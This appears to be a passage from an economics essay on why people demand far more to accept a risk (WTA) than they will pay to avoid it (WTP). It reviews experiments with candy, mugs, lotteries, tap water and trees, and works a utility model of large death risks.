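In the first stage, buyers held a small piece of candy and bid to trade it for a brand-name candy bar. Sellers held the candy bar and stated the payment they would need to trade it for the small piece. The second-best bid set the price, and a computer randomly picked which of the five rounds would count.

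In the first round, buyers offered $0.40 on average and sellers asked for $0.51. By the third round the averages were $0.40 and $0.39, and the small difference in later rounds was not statistically significant. In the shops, the bar cost about 40 cents more than the small piece, so both averages had settled near the difference in market price, as the theory predicts.

In the second stage, the students were each given a free lunch. Buyers had food from a local source, with the usual chance of contamination, and bid to exchange it for food that the researchers had screened so strictly that the chance of illness was 1 in 100 million. Sellers started with the screened food. Everyone also started with $15 and had to eat their lunch to leave with the money. After ten rounds, the students learned how likely the illness was, what its symptoms were, and what a mild case would cost, and then bid for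 ten more rounds.

Each session dealt with one bacterium or parasite. The table shows average bids over the last four rounds, without the highest and lowest bidders.

| Source of illness | Chance of illness per meal | Mean WTP | Mean WTA | WTA/WTP ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Campylobacter* | 1 in 125,000 | $0.88 | $2.29 | 2.6 |
| *Salmonella* | 1 in 137,000 | $0.56 | $1.23 | 2.2 |
| *Staphylococcus aureus* | 1 in 174,000 | $0.91 | $3.33 | 3.7 |
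| *Trichinella spiralis* | 1 in 2.6 million | $0.82 | $5.42 | 6.6 |
| *Clostridium perfringens* | 1 in 26 million | $0.43 | $2.00 | 4.7 |

The gap was statistically significant in every session except the one on *Staphylococcus aureus*, although practice had reduced it a great deal. In the first round on salmonella, sellers asked for an average of $1,572 even after the most extreme bidders were excluded. That average produced the ratio of 2,858 that Horowitz and McConnell left out of their review.

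Another experiment used university coffee mugs, which the campus bookshop sold for $5.20. Sellers at first asked for about 2.7 times what buyers offered, but by the fourth round the average asking price and the average offer were within about 6% of each other. Shogren and colleagues concluded that substitution, rather than attachment to what one already has, probably caused the gap. The economist Gwendolyn Morrison objected that the design was not a true test of such attachment. Shogren and Hayes (1997) summarise her objection in *Resolving Differences in Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, writing that attachment might still be at work in the mug and candy experiments, with an effect too small to be statistically significant. Other experimenters have found a lasting gap for mugs.

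The contrast between candy and contaminated food fits Hanemann's prediction, but it also fits other explanations. Guria and colleagues suggest that the question affects what people think about. Someone considering paying for a safer lunch may think about how unlikely they are to fall ill, while someone considering selling one may imagine being ill after taking money for the risk, and neither thought arises with a candy bar.

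The bids also hardly followed the probabilities. *Campylobacter* was about 200 times as likely to cause illness as *Clostridium perfringens*, yet buyers offered only twice as much to avoid it, and sellers asked for almost the same amount in both cases. The illnesses differ in severity, so the bids need not have been proportional to the risks. Still, it is hard to believe that these students had the precise rate of exchange between money and risk that the theory assumes.

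Sugden's formula makes the substitution explanation look even weaker. For *Campylobacter*, the averages imply that a student who would offer $0.88 for the safer lunch would offer $2.29 if given an extra $2.29. The offer would therefore rise by 62 cents for each extra dollar, even though the students already had $15.

### The elasticities it would take

Horowitz and McConnell (2000), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay and the Income Effect*, applied the formula to the studies they reviewed. The average WTA/WTP ratio of about 10 for health and safety implies that people would put 90 cents of every extra dollar towards the one safety improvement in the survey. For ordinary goods such as mugs, the figure is 66 cents. These shares must add up to one dollar across everything a person wants, so nobody could put 90 cents each towards safer roads and cleaner air.

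The health and safety figure is about 80 when expressed as an elasticity, which means that a 1% rise in income would raise WTP by 80%. Researchers who measure the effect of income directly, by comparing what richer and poorer people would pay, usually find an elasticity below 1. The conflict appears even within single studies. In the survey of duck hunters, the gap between $247 and $1,044 implies an elasticity of about 37, but the hunters' answers gave one of 0.47. Errors in reported income could make the measured elasticity too low, but hardly by the factor of almost 80 that separates 0.47 from 37.

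As Hanemann's theory predicts, ratios are highest for health and public goods, which have few substitutes, and lower for mugs and lotteries. But the theory is hard to test more closely because economists have little direct evidence on how readily people would substitute other things for safety or a clean environment. *Heterogeneous Substitutability Preferences* (2024) describes an experiment that elicited such preferences directly from individuals for environmental goods, and presents it as the first of its kind.

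Everyday behaviour suggests that people will accept other goods in place of some safety when the risks are small. Guria and colleagues point out that most people know driving is more dangerous than taking public transport, but many drive anyway because it is quicker and more convenient. They call the elasticities that Hanemann's explanation would need "phenomenally implausible".

Horowitz and McConnell see two ways to interpret the conflict. Either surveys fail to measure people's preferences, perhaps only in questions about WTA, or people do not have the kind of preferences standard theory describes. Sugden's formula cannot show which is right.

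### When the risk of death is large

The argument against Hanemann's explanation depends on the sums being small compared with what people have, and they are not small when the risk is large. A simple model shows how the two prices then diverge, even for a person with no attachment to the status quo.

Suppose the woman's lifetime wealth, including everything she will earn, is *w*, measured in units of $2 million. Her utility, a measure of how good an outcome is for her, is 6 − 1/*w* if she lives and 0 if she dies. She starts with *w* = 1, so her utility if she lives is 5, and a little extra wealth raises it at a rate of 1 per unit. She therefore trades small risks of death for money at 5 units of wealth per expected death, which is a VSL of $10 million.

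To find her WTP, suppose she faces a risk of death *d*. Her expected utility is 5(1 − *d*). If she pays *x* to remove the risk, she will certainly live, with wealth of 1 − *x*. Her WTP is the payment that makes these situations equally good:

6 − 1/(1 − *x*) = 5(1 − *d*)

1/(1 − *x*) = 1 + 5*d*

*x* = 5*d*/(1 + 5*d*).

To find her WTA, suppose she is safe and has a utility of 5. If she accepts the risk in return for a sum *z*, she has a chance of 1 − *d* of living to enjoy wealth of 1 + *z*. Her WTA is the sum that leaves her expected utility unchanged:

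(1 − *d*)[6 − 1/(1 + *z*)] = 5

1/(1 + *z*) = (1 − 6*d*)/(1 − *d*)

*z* = 5*d*/(1 − 6*d*).

Multiplying *x* and *z* by $2 million gives the prices in the table.

| Risk of death | WTP to remove it | WTA to take it on | WTA/WTP ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $999.50 | $1,000.60 | 1.001 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $9,950 | $10,060 | 1.01 |
| 1% | $95,000 | $106,000 | 1.1 |
| 5% | $400,000 | $714,000 | 1.8 |
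| 10% | $667,000 | $2.5 million | 3.75 |
| 15% | $857,000 | $15 million | 17.5 |
| 1 in 6 | $909,000 | No finite sum | None |

At a risk of 1 in 10,000, the two prices differ by about 0.1%. The ratio of willingness to accept to willingness to pay would reach 5, close to the average that Tuncel and Hammitt found for health and safety, only at a risk of about 11%, more than a thousand times as high.

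The woman would refuse any sum if her chance of death were one in six or higher. Her utility while alive could never quite reach 6, however rich she became. Even a utility of 6, with a one in six chance of death, would give her an expected utility of only 5, which she already has. No payment could make the trade worthwhile, so her refusal would not be a protest or a bargaining position.

The numbers are only an illustration, and they depend heavily on two assumptions. One is that utility has an upper limit. If her utility while alive were 5 plus the natural logarithm of *w*, which rises without limit, she would still have a VSL of $10 million for small risks. She would accept $1.5 million for a 10% risk, $3.4 million for a one in six risk, and about $295 million for a 50% risk. The gap still widens quickly, but there is always some price she would accept. Amiran and Hagen (2003), in *Willingness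 To Pay and Willingness To Accept*, make the related point about Hanemann's theory that WTA can be infinite even when other goods can partly replace the one at stake, as long as there is a limit to how much they can make up for.

The other assumption is that money is worth nothing to her if she dies. Many people want to leave money to their families, so compensation has some value to them even if they die. Suppose her utility in death is 1 − 1/*w*, so that an extra dollar matters as much to her after death as in life. Her WTA for a 10% risk then falls from $2.5 million to $2 million, and the risk at which she refuses any sum rises from one in six to one in five. Concern for her family could also raise her WTA if they depended on her for more than money.

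### Danger to one person or to many

WTP for a given improvement also depends on how much danger a person already faces. For this reason, Weinstein, Shepard and Pliskin (1980) concluded in *The Economic Value of Changing Mortality Probabilities* that there is no unique value per life saved.

In *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996) identified two opposing effects. Under the "dead-anyway" effect, a person who will probably die has little reason to save money and may rationally spend almost everything on a small chance of survival. The "high-payment" effect limits this spending, because each further dollar is harder to give up as a person grows poorer.

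Russian roulette illustrates the dead-anyway effect. In the model above, the woman would pay $909,000 to remove the only bullet from a six-chamber gun. If there were four bullets, she would pay $1.25 million to remove one, although her chance of death would fall by the same one-sixth. Pratt and Zeckhauser note that people tend instead to value removing the last bullet more. The shoppers in Greensboro similarly offered a large premium for a completely safe product.

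The high-payment effect matters when many small risks are compared with one large one. Suppose a toxic waste dump adds 1 in 10,000 to the risk of death of each of 1,000 neighbours, or 0.1 expected deaths in total. If they all had the preferences in the model, they would together pay about $1 million to remove the dump. Pratt and Zeckhauser use almost the same example, and observe that one person who faced a one-tenth risk would hardly spend $1 million to escape it. In the model, that person would pay $667,000.

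They add in a footnote that wealth has the opposite effect on WTA. The 1,000 neighbours would accept about $1 million between them, but one person would need $2.5 million to take on the whole risk. Concentrating the danger on a single person would therefore save the owner a third of a million dollars if compensation equalled WTP, but add $1.5 million to the bill if it equalled WTA.

Some critics object to any method that values the same expected number of deaths differently. *How to value a person's life* explains that the compensation a person needs does not grow in proportion to the probability of death, and treats this as a conflict between standard cost–benefit analysis and expected utility theory. The conflict matters only when some people face a substantial chance of being killed.

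Pratt and Zeckhauser propose a correction for public spending on safety. They ask what people would agree to before they knew how rich they would be or what dangers they would face. These people would not want the government to spend more on patients close to death merely because those patients had almost no other use for their own money. The government spends everyone's money, which still has other uses. If everyone were equally wealthy, people would want the last dollar spent on each group to reduce risk by the same amount. The proposal is about how to distribute protection and does not settle what someone should receive for bearing a danger that another person has created.

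### The range that surveys have missed

Few surveys can be compared with the lower rows of the table, because researchers usually ask about very small changes in risk, often 1 in 100,000. According to Herrera-Araujo, Rheinberger and Hammitt (2022), in *Valuing non-marginal changes in mortality and morbidity risk*, researchers have rarely used large reductions in risk to measure WTP because the income and dead-anyway effects would distort the result.

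Many people, however, cannot make much sense of small risks. Herrera-Araujo and colleagues cite a review of 405 VSL studies, fewer than 20% of which found that people would pay even somewhat more for a larger risk reduction. They propose asking about reductions of several percentage points and then correcting the answers mathematically. So far they have tried this only on simulated respondents, and only for WTP.

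Standard theory thus predicts almost no gap for small risks, where surveys have found a large one, and possibly an unlimited gap for large risks, which surveys have hardly studied. It can explain why someone would refuse any sum for a one in five chance of death, but not why some shoppers refused any sum for one more injury of each type per 10,000 bottles.

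## Whether loss aversion and the endowment effect explain the gap

Loss aversion, unlike standard theory, can explain a large gap between willingness to accept and willingness to pay even when the risk is tiny. Economists usually demonstrate the effect in experiments with coffee mugs.

Suppose a student would be equally happy to receive a mug or $4 as a present. Call this value *G*, and suppose that she multiplies every loss by *λ*, a number above 1. If she buys a mug, she gains the mug and loses money, so the most she will pay is given by

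*λ* × WTP = *G*, or WTP = *G* ÷ *λ*.

If she owns a mug and sells it, she gains money and loses the mug, so the least she will take is

WTA = *λ* × *G*.

The ratio of WTA to WTP is therefore *λ*². If *λ* is 1.5, she will pay at most $2.67 for a mug and sell one for no less than $6, a ratio of 2.25.

*G* does not appear in the ratio, so the ratio is the same for a small risk as for a large one. The woman beside the factory would pay $1,000 and ask for $5,000 if the tank were otherwise worth about $2,240 a year to her and her *λ* were about 2.24.

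However, a single *λ* cannot fit every kind of good. Tuncel and Hammitt's average ratios imply a *λ* of about 1.2 for ordinary goods and 2.3 for health and safety. Loss aversion may vary between goods, but the theory does not explain why it would be stronger for health and safety.

### Mugs, pens and tokens

The best-known evidence comes from *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1990). In the first experiment, 44 Cornell University students began by trading tokens that they could redeem for cash, with a different value for each student. The experimenters then gave every second student a mug that sold for $6 at the campus bookshop. Owners marked the prices at which they would sell, and the others marked the prices at which they would buy. There were four rounds, and the experimenters carried out the trades from one round picked at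 random.

The experimenters gave out the mugs without regard to who wanted them, so about half, or 11, should have been traded in each round. Only 4, 1, 2 and 2 were. The median owner wanted $5.25 in every round, while the median buyer offered between $2.25 and $2.75. Pens also sold less often than expected. By contrast, the tokens were traded 33 times over three rounds, exactly as often as predicted. The students evidently understood how to trade and had no habit of haggling that prevented trades.

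Kahneman and colleagues attributed the missing trades to an endowment effect, in which people value a thing more because they already have it. Two later experiments included a group of "choosers", who did not own a mug but could choose to receive either one or cash. Choosers and sellers would both leave with either a mug or money, so a difference in wealth could not explain a difference in their prices.

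| University | Buyers' median | Choosers' median | Sellers' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon Fraser | $2.87 | $3.12 | $7.12 |
| British Columbia | $2.00 | $3.50 | $7.00 |

The choosers had nothing to lose, so their price is an estimate of *G*. Sellers asked for at least twice as much. Buyers at Simon Fraser offered almost as much as choosers, which suggests they hardly felt paying as a loss. The experimenters concluded that the gap came mostly from reluctance to sell, although the buyers at British Columbia were clearly reluctant to buy.

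The effect also appears when no money is involved. In an earlier experiment by Knetsch, 89% of students who had received a mug kept it when offered a chocolate bar in exchange. Only 10% of those who had received the chocolate gave it up for a mug. Among students who started with neither and chose between the two, 56% took the mug.

Kahneman and his co-authors regard loss aversion as a basic feature of people's preferences that experience is unlikely to remove. If they are right, an official has a reason to respect the woman's $5,000. But the students valued their mugs more within minutes of receiving them, and the experiments ended too soon to show how long they would have missed a mug they sold. If the neighbours mind a new tank much less than they expected when they named their prices, part of their WTA reflects a mistaken forecast, even though they are loss-averse.

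### Whether people understand the question

Some economists think the gap comes from confusion about how the experiments work. Kahneman and his co-authors found little sign that the two prices converged as students gained experience, but in one of their own experiments, with 74 students, the sellers' median price for a mug fell from 3.8 times the buyers' to 1.8 times over five rounds.

In many experiments, a seller states the lowest price she would accept, a price is drawn at random, and she sells at the drawn price if it is at least as high as hers. She has no reason to exaggerate, because if a mug is worth $4 to her but she says $6, she will miss a sale she would have liked whenever the drawn price is $5. A seller who is used to bargaining may exaggerate anyway.

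In *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap, the "endowment effect," subject misconceptions* (2005), Plott and Zeiler combined the precautions that earlier experimenters had used separately. They kept answers anonymous, trained people in the random-price procedure, and gave them paid practice. The gap for mugs disappeared. Kahneman and his co-authors had also used random prices in one experiment and still found a median of $5.75 for sellers and $2.25 for buyers, so the training and practice may have made the difference.

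The practice rounds used lotteries, and those rounds still showed a gap. Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) pointed this out and ran new experiments, in which they again found a persistent gap for lotteries but none for mugs. This matters for health and safety because accepting a risk is more like holding a lottery ticket than owning a mug.

Plott and Zeiler (2010), in *Endowment Effect Theory, Subject Misconceptions and Enhancement Effect Theory*, replied that they had never meant the lottery rounds as a test, and that the abstract of their 2005 paper should have said so. They argued that people misunderstood the lotteries themselves. In the new experiments, about 23% of the answers put an irrational price even on lotteries that paid a fixed sum for certain.

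A lottery with prizes of £3.50 and £1.50 should be worth something in between. In the new experiments, however, 7.3% of selling prices were at or above the higher prize and only 1.8% were at or below the lower one. Among buying prices, the figures were 3.8% and 14%. Plott and Zeiler suspect that sellers tend to expect the good outcome and buyers the bad one, so they are in effect pricing different lotteries.

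About 9% of selling prices and 18% of buying prices were this extreme, and they cannot show what everyone else believed. But something similar could happen with a tank. If being asked to accept the tank makes the woman overestimate the chance of a leak, an official should correct her WTA for that error. The official should be just as ready to correct her WTP, which will be too low if being asked to pay makes her underestimate that chance.

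Even the result for mugs is in doubt. Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, tried to replicate the 2005 experiment and found that the gap persisted despite the training. Confusion probably enlarges some gaps, especially in surveys where people answer an unfamiliar question only once, but it is unlikely to explain all of them.

### People who dislike losing gambles

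If loss aversion causes the gap, people who are more averse to losses should have a larger gap. Researchers can measure loss aversion separately by offering gambles. A person with a high *λ* will turn down an even chance of winning or losing $5, and may pay to avoid it.

Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, tested this prediction in four surveys of representative samples of American adults, with a total of 4,000 participants. Each person gave a buying price and a selling price for two lottery tickets, one of which offered an even chance of about $10 or nothing. They also made choices about gambles with possible losses, and were paid real money based on some of their answers. Because the surveys used lottery tickets instead of mugs, a defender of the theory could not explain a failed prediction by saying that people have one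 *λ* for mugs and another for money.

On average, people would sell a ticket for 90% of its expected value but would pay only 68% to buy one. About 58% asked for more than they would pay, 12% gave equal prices, and 30% would pay more than they asked. The true share in the last group may be smaller because the survey measured prices only within ranges.

The researchers measured loss aversion in three ways. Two of the measures had no detectable relationship with the gap. On the third, more loss-averse people had smaller gaps, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Careless answers are an unlikely explanation, because people gave similar answers to two versions of the same kind of question, and the researchers corrected for the remaining noise.

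Chapman and colleagues cite two studies that did find the predicted relationship, one among students at Brown University and another that used a physical object with a German sample. Their own data showed hints of it among people with the highest scores on an intelligence test. But a later survey of a representative German sample again found no relationship.

The results weaken the claim that one trait explains both why people refuse gambles and why they ask so much for what they own, though they do not show that people are indifferent to losses. An official therefore cannot cite the large literature on gambles as proof that the woman's high WTA is a genuine preference.

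Her WTP may also be a poor guide to her WTA. In the surveys, the two had a slight negative correlation, about −0.1, so what someone would pay was almost no help in predicting what they would accept. Multiplying WTP by a standard ratio, as Knetsch has suggested, might give the official a reasonable average for a town but very little information about any one resident.

When only a few dollars are at stake, standard theory predicts that people will value a ticket at close to its expected value. In the surveys, the average selling price was much closer to that value than the average buying price was, so the results also don't suggest that WTA is the inaccurate price.

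One response is to let the weight on losses change from one deal to another. Charles-Cadogan (2026), in *Reference Dependence and the Structure of the WTA/WTP Gap*, proves that with a fixed weight, the theory has no mechanism for closing the gap as the size of the deal changes. In his model the weight can move towards 1, where the gap disappears, as a deal becomes larger, more familiar or more like an ordinary market purchase. This would fit the smaller gaps that Tuncel and Hammitt found among experienced people. But the paper is purely theoretical, and a weight that varies with the deal is less help to an official when the deal is new, such as one involving a tank of toxic gas.

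### Holding out for a better deal

Ray Weaver and Shane Frederick proposed in 2012 that people ask for high prices because they do not want to make a bad deal. A student who cares little about her mug may still refuse to sell it for $3 if she knows the shop charges $6, because she would feel cheated.

This account predicts a different pattern than loss aversion does. Suppose the shop price is $6 and people avoid any trade on worse terms. A student who values a mug at $3 will pay up to $3 for one but ask for $6 to sell it. Another who values it at $8 will pay no more than $6 but ask for $8 to sell it. The market price raises the first student's WTA and lowers the second student's WTP. Under loss aversion with a single *λ*, each price would differ from the student's own value by the same proportion, whether that value was high or low.

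In data from experiments with buyers, sellers and choosers, Lunn and Lunn found that people who placed a lower value on the item set a proportionally higher WTA, and people who placed a higher value on it set a proportionally lower WTP. They explain this with a model in which people act as if they will have other chances to trade. Outside a laboratory, a seller who turns down a poor offer can often wait for a better one, so it makes sense for her to ask for more than the item is worth to her.

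The mug experiments give the idea mixed support. At Cornell, the median selling price of $5.25 was close to the shop price of $6. But the pens had a visible price tag of $3.98, and the median owner would sell one for between $1.75 and $2.50. If pen owners took the shop price into account, they followed it much less strictly than in the example.

Living beside a tank has no shop price, so the woman may instead compare an offer with what the factory can afford or what another town received. Suppose the tank makes her $2,000 worse off, but she asks for $5,000 because she has heard that the owner will earn $8,000 per neighbour. She has made no mistake, and in a real negotiation she is entitled to ask for that much. But an official who wants to know how much the tank harms her should use $2,000. On this account, WTA overstates the loss because it is a preference about the terms of a deal.

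### Caution about one's own values

Most people have never had to decide what a 1 in 10,000 risk of death is worth to them. Cautious utility, a theory by Simone Cerreia-Vioglio, David Dillenberger and Pietro Ortoleva, starts from people's uncertainty about such values. Suppose the woman thinks that being free of the tank is worth somewhere between $1,000 and $5,000 a year to her, but can't be more exact. If she is cautious, she will pay no more than $1,000, in case the true value is that low, and accept no less than $5,000, in case it is that high.

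According to Chapman and colleagues, the theory also allows for people who dislike gambles with losses for a separate reason, namely that they are unsure how to weigh a possible gain against a possible loss. Someone may be cautious about one kind of comparison and not the other, so the theory can fit the researchers' finding that the gap and loss aversion are unrelated. Their results also fit another theory, that people focus too much on the attractive features of things they have received for free.

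There is also some direct evidence that uncertainty affects the gap. *Value and Outcome Uncertainty as Explanations for the WTA vs WTP Disparity* reports a laboratory experiment that controlled an item's value and how uncertain people were about it. The gap generally grew with that uncertainty. When people were unsure of the item's value, an option to revise the deal later made the gap smaller, as one would expect if the gap is partly a safety margin, because people need less of a margin when they can undo a mistake.

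Caution could help explain why the ratios are higher for health and safety than for mugs. A student can look up what mugs cost and has probably bought one before, while the woman has little experience putting a price on a small chance of death.

On this account, neither price is an error, but neither is her best estimate of the harm. A payment of $5,000 ensures that she is no worse off on any valuation of the harm she considers reasonable, and $1,000 is the most she can pay with the same assurance. An official who wants to be confident that the neighbours are fully compensated should use WTA. One who is comparing the total harm with the owner's gain might prefer a figure between the two prices, though the theory does not determine which. Better information could narrow the gap, so it would be reasonable to give it to the neighbours before asking them for a price.

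### Dirty water and lower bills

Mugs and lottery tickets still differ from health risks. When Viscusi and his co-authors surveyed shoppers in 1987, they could not tell whether people objected to the added danger or placed a low value on the money they would receive for it, because an ordinary comparison of WTA and WTP changes both the risk and the money. To measure WTP, researchers raise a person's costs and lower the risk, and to measure WTA they lower the costs and raise the risk.

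*Reference-Dependent Valuations of Risk* (Viscusi and Huber, 2012) separated the two by asking about all four combinations in a survey of a nationally representative sample of 4,745 American adults. The survey described a stomach illness from contaminated tap water that lasts about a week and causes nausea, diarrhoea and sometimes a fever. All respondents started from their present water bill and a risk of 50 illnesses per 1,000 people a year, and each answered only one version of the question.

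In the WTA version, for example, the water company could switch to a cheaper treatment that would cut the bill by $100 a year but raise the risk to 70 per 1,000. A respondent who found the two treatments equally good would value each extra 1 in 1,000 risk at $5. The survey then adjusted the offer until the respondent was indifferent or changed their mind.

| Choice | Who holds the money at stake | Mean value of a 1 in 1,000 risk | Median |
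|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a higher bill for a lower risk, or keep things as they are (WTP) | Respondent | $12.50 | $4.10 |
| Accept either a higher bill or a higher risk | Respondent | $12.52 | $4.12 |
| Receive either a lower bill or a lower risk | Water company | $22.80 | $7.75 |
| Accept a higher risk for a lower bill, or keep things as they are (WTA) | Water company | $57.10 | $19.03 |

Mean WTA was about 4.6 times mean WTP, according to a statistical model that allows for people whose true values lay beyond the range of the questions. Simply averaging the answers, with the end of the range used for these people, gives a ratio of only about 2.1. More than a fifth of the sample had reached an end of the range, so the exact size of the gap depends a good deal on the model.

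Respondents who could pay to prevent a new danger valued safety at $12.52, almost the same as those who could pay to reduce an existing risk. This is surprising because a loss-averse person should value safety more when facing a new danger.

Whether the bill rose or fell affected the valuations in both comparisons. When the risk was falling, respondents valued the reduction at $22.80 if the alternative was a lower bill and at $12.50 if they had to pay a higher one. When the risk was rising, the figures were $57.10 and $12.52. Viscusi and Huber therefore attribute most of the gap to how people treat money, particularly the low weight they give a saving compared with an extra cost. People who weigh money this way need a larger saving to make up for the same danger.

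That conclusion needs qualifying because the two effects are not independent. A rising risk added $34.30 to people's values when bills were falling, but only $0.02 when bills were rising. If the effects were independent, the rise in risk would have multiplied values by about 2.5 in both cases, and the second figure in the table would have been about $31. The share of the $44.60 gap that comes from money therefore depends on which change one counts first. It is $10.30 if the money change comes first and $44.58 if the risk change does. The average is about $27, or roughly 60% of the gap. Most of the gap appeared only when people both took money and faced more risk.

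The mug experiments had a similar pattern. At British Columbia, choosers asked for 1.75 times what buyers offered, and sellers asked for twice what choosers did. For tap water, the ratios are 1.8 and 2.5. Kahneman and his co-authors took such figures as evidence that people were reluctant to give up the mug. But they had no group that had to lose either a mug or money. A comparison with that kind of group led Viscusi and Huber to put more weight on money. An experiment with cans of Coke did include such a group, and its result was much like the one for tap water.

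For the woman beside the factory, this suggests that who must pay could matter more than whether the tank is old or new. If the neighbours behaved like the respondents, they would pay about as much to remove an existing tank as to stop a new one, and would ask the much higher price only when the owner had to pay them. This casts some doubt on the view that a new danger deserves a higher value simply because people experience it as a loss.

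It is less clear whether an official should respect this way of treating money. The difference may be an error, since a dollar saved buys as much as a dollar spent would have, and the sums here were at most $120 a year. Viscusi and Huber estimate that income effects changed people's values by less than a penny. But if people truly mind paying more than they enjoy saving, a low payment will leave them feeling worse off, and someone who takes money in return for danger might reasonably want much more.

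The survey may also have made the savings look less valuable. When a proposed saving was larger than the whole water bill, respondents had to imagine getting the rest through lower taxes or costs for other goods. Anyone who doubted that would have asked for more. Such doubts would be a reason to fix the survey before relying on its WTA figures.

The illness was also mild. Most people recover within two weeks, and they can avoid much of the risk by using a filter or bottled water. The economists treated it as equivalent to losing a sum of money, which would be a poor assumption for death or permanent injury. In an early survey that Kahneman and his co-authors cite, Thaler asked about a 1 in 1,000 risk of sudden death and found that people wanted roughly 10 to 100 times as much to accept it as they would pay to remove it. His two questions differed both in whether people paid or received money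 and in whether the risk was removed or added, so comparing the answers cannot show whether fear of the new danger plays a larger part when the danger is death.

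## Whether moral outrage at imposition belongs in the price

Some of the $5,000 the woman wants for living beside a new tank may have little to do with her risk of death. She may be angry that the owner would endanger her family for profit, and name a high price to show it. She may also feel that if she took the money and the tank later killed the children next door, she would share the blame. An official who suspected this would have to decide whether anger and guilt are part of the harm the owner should pay for.

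Loss aversion differs from outrage and complicity because it depends on how far a change takes her below her reference state, not on who caused it. Outrage depends on what the owner has done and why, while complicity, the sense of taking part in a wrong, depends on her own role.

### The same danger with a different cause

Suppose gas seeps naturally from the ground on another street, adding 1 in 10,000 to each resident's yearly risk of death, just as the tank would. Loss aversion predicts that a resident would want as much for bearing this risk as the woman beside the factory does. If outrage matters, the resident would want less, say $3,000, and the other $2,000 of the woman's price reflects her anger at the owner. If complicity matters, the woman's price should also depend on what she has to do, and she might ask for more if the tank needed only her signature than if hers were one of a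 thousand.

In 1999, Walker and colleagues found a larger gap between WTA and WTP when environmental damage had a human cause than when it had a natural one. Thomas Brown, an economist at the US Forest Service, and his co-authors reached a similar conclusion in a 2005 paper, *The judged seriousness of an environmental loss is a matter of what caused it*. But a judgment of seriousness is not a price, and a human cause can make a loss look worse for reasons other than anger, such as the risk that a company that has spilled a chemical once may spill it again.

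Outrage cannot explain every gap between willingness to accept and willingness to pay. Guria and colleagues doubt that protest has much to do with the gap for private goods of little moral significance, such as mugs and pens. Their survey in New Zealand found a large gap even though respondents were only choosing between two places to live and had nobody obvious to be angry with.

Viscusi and Huber's survey about tap water also fits the hypothesis poorly. When the alternative was a higher bill, respondents facing a new danger valued safety no more highly than people with an existing one. They valued it much more highly than those people when they would get a lower bill in return for accepting the danger. This pattern fits reluctance to take money for a danger better than it fits anger at being exposed to one. But the higher bill may have annoyed people too, and that could have hidden any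 anger about the risk.

### Trees, eggs and mice

*An Experimental Examination of Intrinsic Values as a Source of the WTA-WTP Disparity* (Rebecca Boyce and colleagues, 1992) tested whether responsibility for a death affects prices. The experiment used Norfolk Island pines, houseplants that look like small pine trees. Buyers started with $40, and sellers with $30 and a tree. After ten practice rounds, everyone named a price in a round that counted, and a randomly drawn sum determined whether they traded.

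The experimenters told some participants that they would kill any tree that nobody bought or kept. To make the threat believable, they had one participant, chosen at random, watch the killing and report back to the others. They told the remaining participants nothing about what would happen to the trees.

| What participants heard | Mean WTP | Mean WTA | WTA/WTP ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the trees' future | $4.81 | $8.00 | 1.7 |
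| The experimenters would kill the trees | $7.81 | $18.43 | 2.4 |

Buyers offered $3.00 more when their money would save a tree. If the threat to the tree had raised both prices in the same proportion, sellers would have asked for about $13, but they asked for over $5 more than that. A buyer who offered too little and a seller who accepted an offer both left a tree to die, but the seller may have felt more responsible because he had handed it over for cash.

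The experiment does not completely isolate the effect of responsibility. The threat also changed what was at stake, from who would own the plant to whether it would live, and people may be more averse to a plant's death than to losing ownership of it. A cleaner test would have had the plant killed in every condition and varied only the seller's part in killing it.

An experiment with eggs had a similar result. The mean WTA and WTP were almost the same for conventional eggs, but for ecological eggs the mean WTA was more than 1.5 times the mean WTP. The researchers compared this with the result for trees and tentatively concluded that the gap grows with people's moral responsibility.

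A German experiment came closer to changing only the person's part in the outcome. Legal Planet's *On our reading list market framing and morality* (2013) describes how the experimenters offered people money to let a mouse be killed. Just over 45% of those who decided alone gave up their mouse for 10 euros. When sellers had to bargain with a buyer, 72% were willing to give up their mouse. In a market with nine sellers and seven buyers, 76% were willing, and sellers asked for only 5 euros. The experimenters did not find the same effect for credit at a local shop, a morally neutral good.

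They suggested that people may feel less responsible in a market, that seeing others trade may make trading look acceptable, and that haggling may draw attention away from the mouse. Whichever explanation is right, neighbours who behaved like the sellers would accept lower prices if the owner bargained with all of them at once than if each decided alone, although the tank would be just as dangerous.

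### Feelings about the trade

Feelings other than anger could also raise a price. *The role of affect in the WTA/WTP disparity* (Peters, Slovic and Gregory, 2003) reports four studies of lottery tickets. Buyers who felt better about owning a ticket would pay more for it, and sellers who felt worse about no longer having one asked for more. The gap between selling and buying prices tended to be larger for tickets that aroused stronger feelings. Buyers and sellers also focused on different numbers when they set their prices.

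Offering to buy someone's lottery ticket doesn't wrong them, so these studies show that feelings can widen the gap between willingness to accept and willingness to pay without any moral objection. A strong emotional reaction to the tank therefore doesn't establish that the woman is outraged. She may be imagining how much she would regret taking the money.

In *The Willingness to Pay-Willingness to Accept Gap Revisited*, Biel, Johansson-Stenman and Nilsson (2011) noted that the gap for ordinary consumer goods had disappeared in some careful experiments. They predicted that it would remain for goods that people see as moral, such as contributions to a good cause. Participants made a yes-or-no choice with real money, and the researchers also measured their emotions and moral views. The results were consistent with the prediction that differences in emotion and moral perception largely account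 for the gap. An earlier version of the study, *Emotions, Morality and Public Goods*, names regret as one of the emotions.

Here too, "complicity" describes the feeling more naturally than "outrage". A person who takes money away from a good cause has no wrongdoer to be angry with, but may feel ashamed. The woman could feel both anger and shame, since the tank would endanger other people as well as her.

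An official who wants to correct mistakes should care whether people are angry or afraid. Psychologists have found that anger makes people more optimistic about unrelated risks, while fear makes them more pessimistic. If the woman's price is high because fear makes her overestimate the chance of a leak, better information might lower it. If she is angry, she may already understand the danger, and a leaflet about probabilities could make her angrier.

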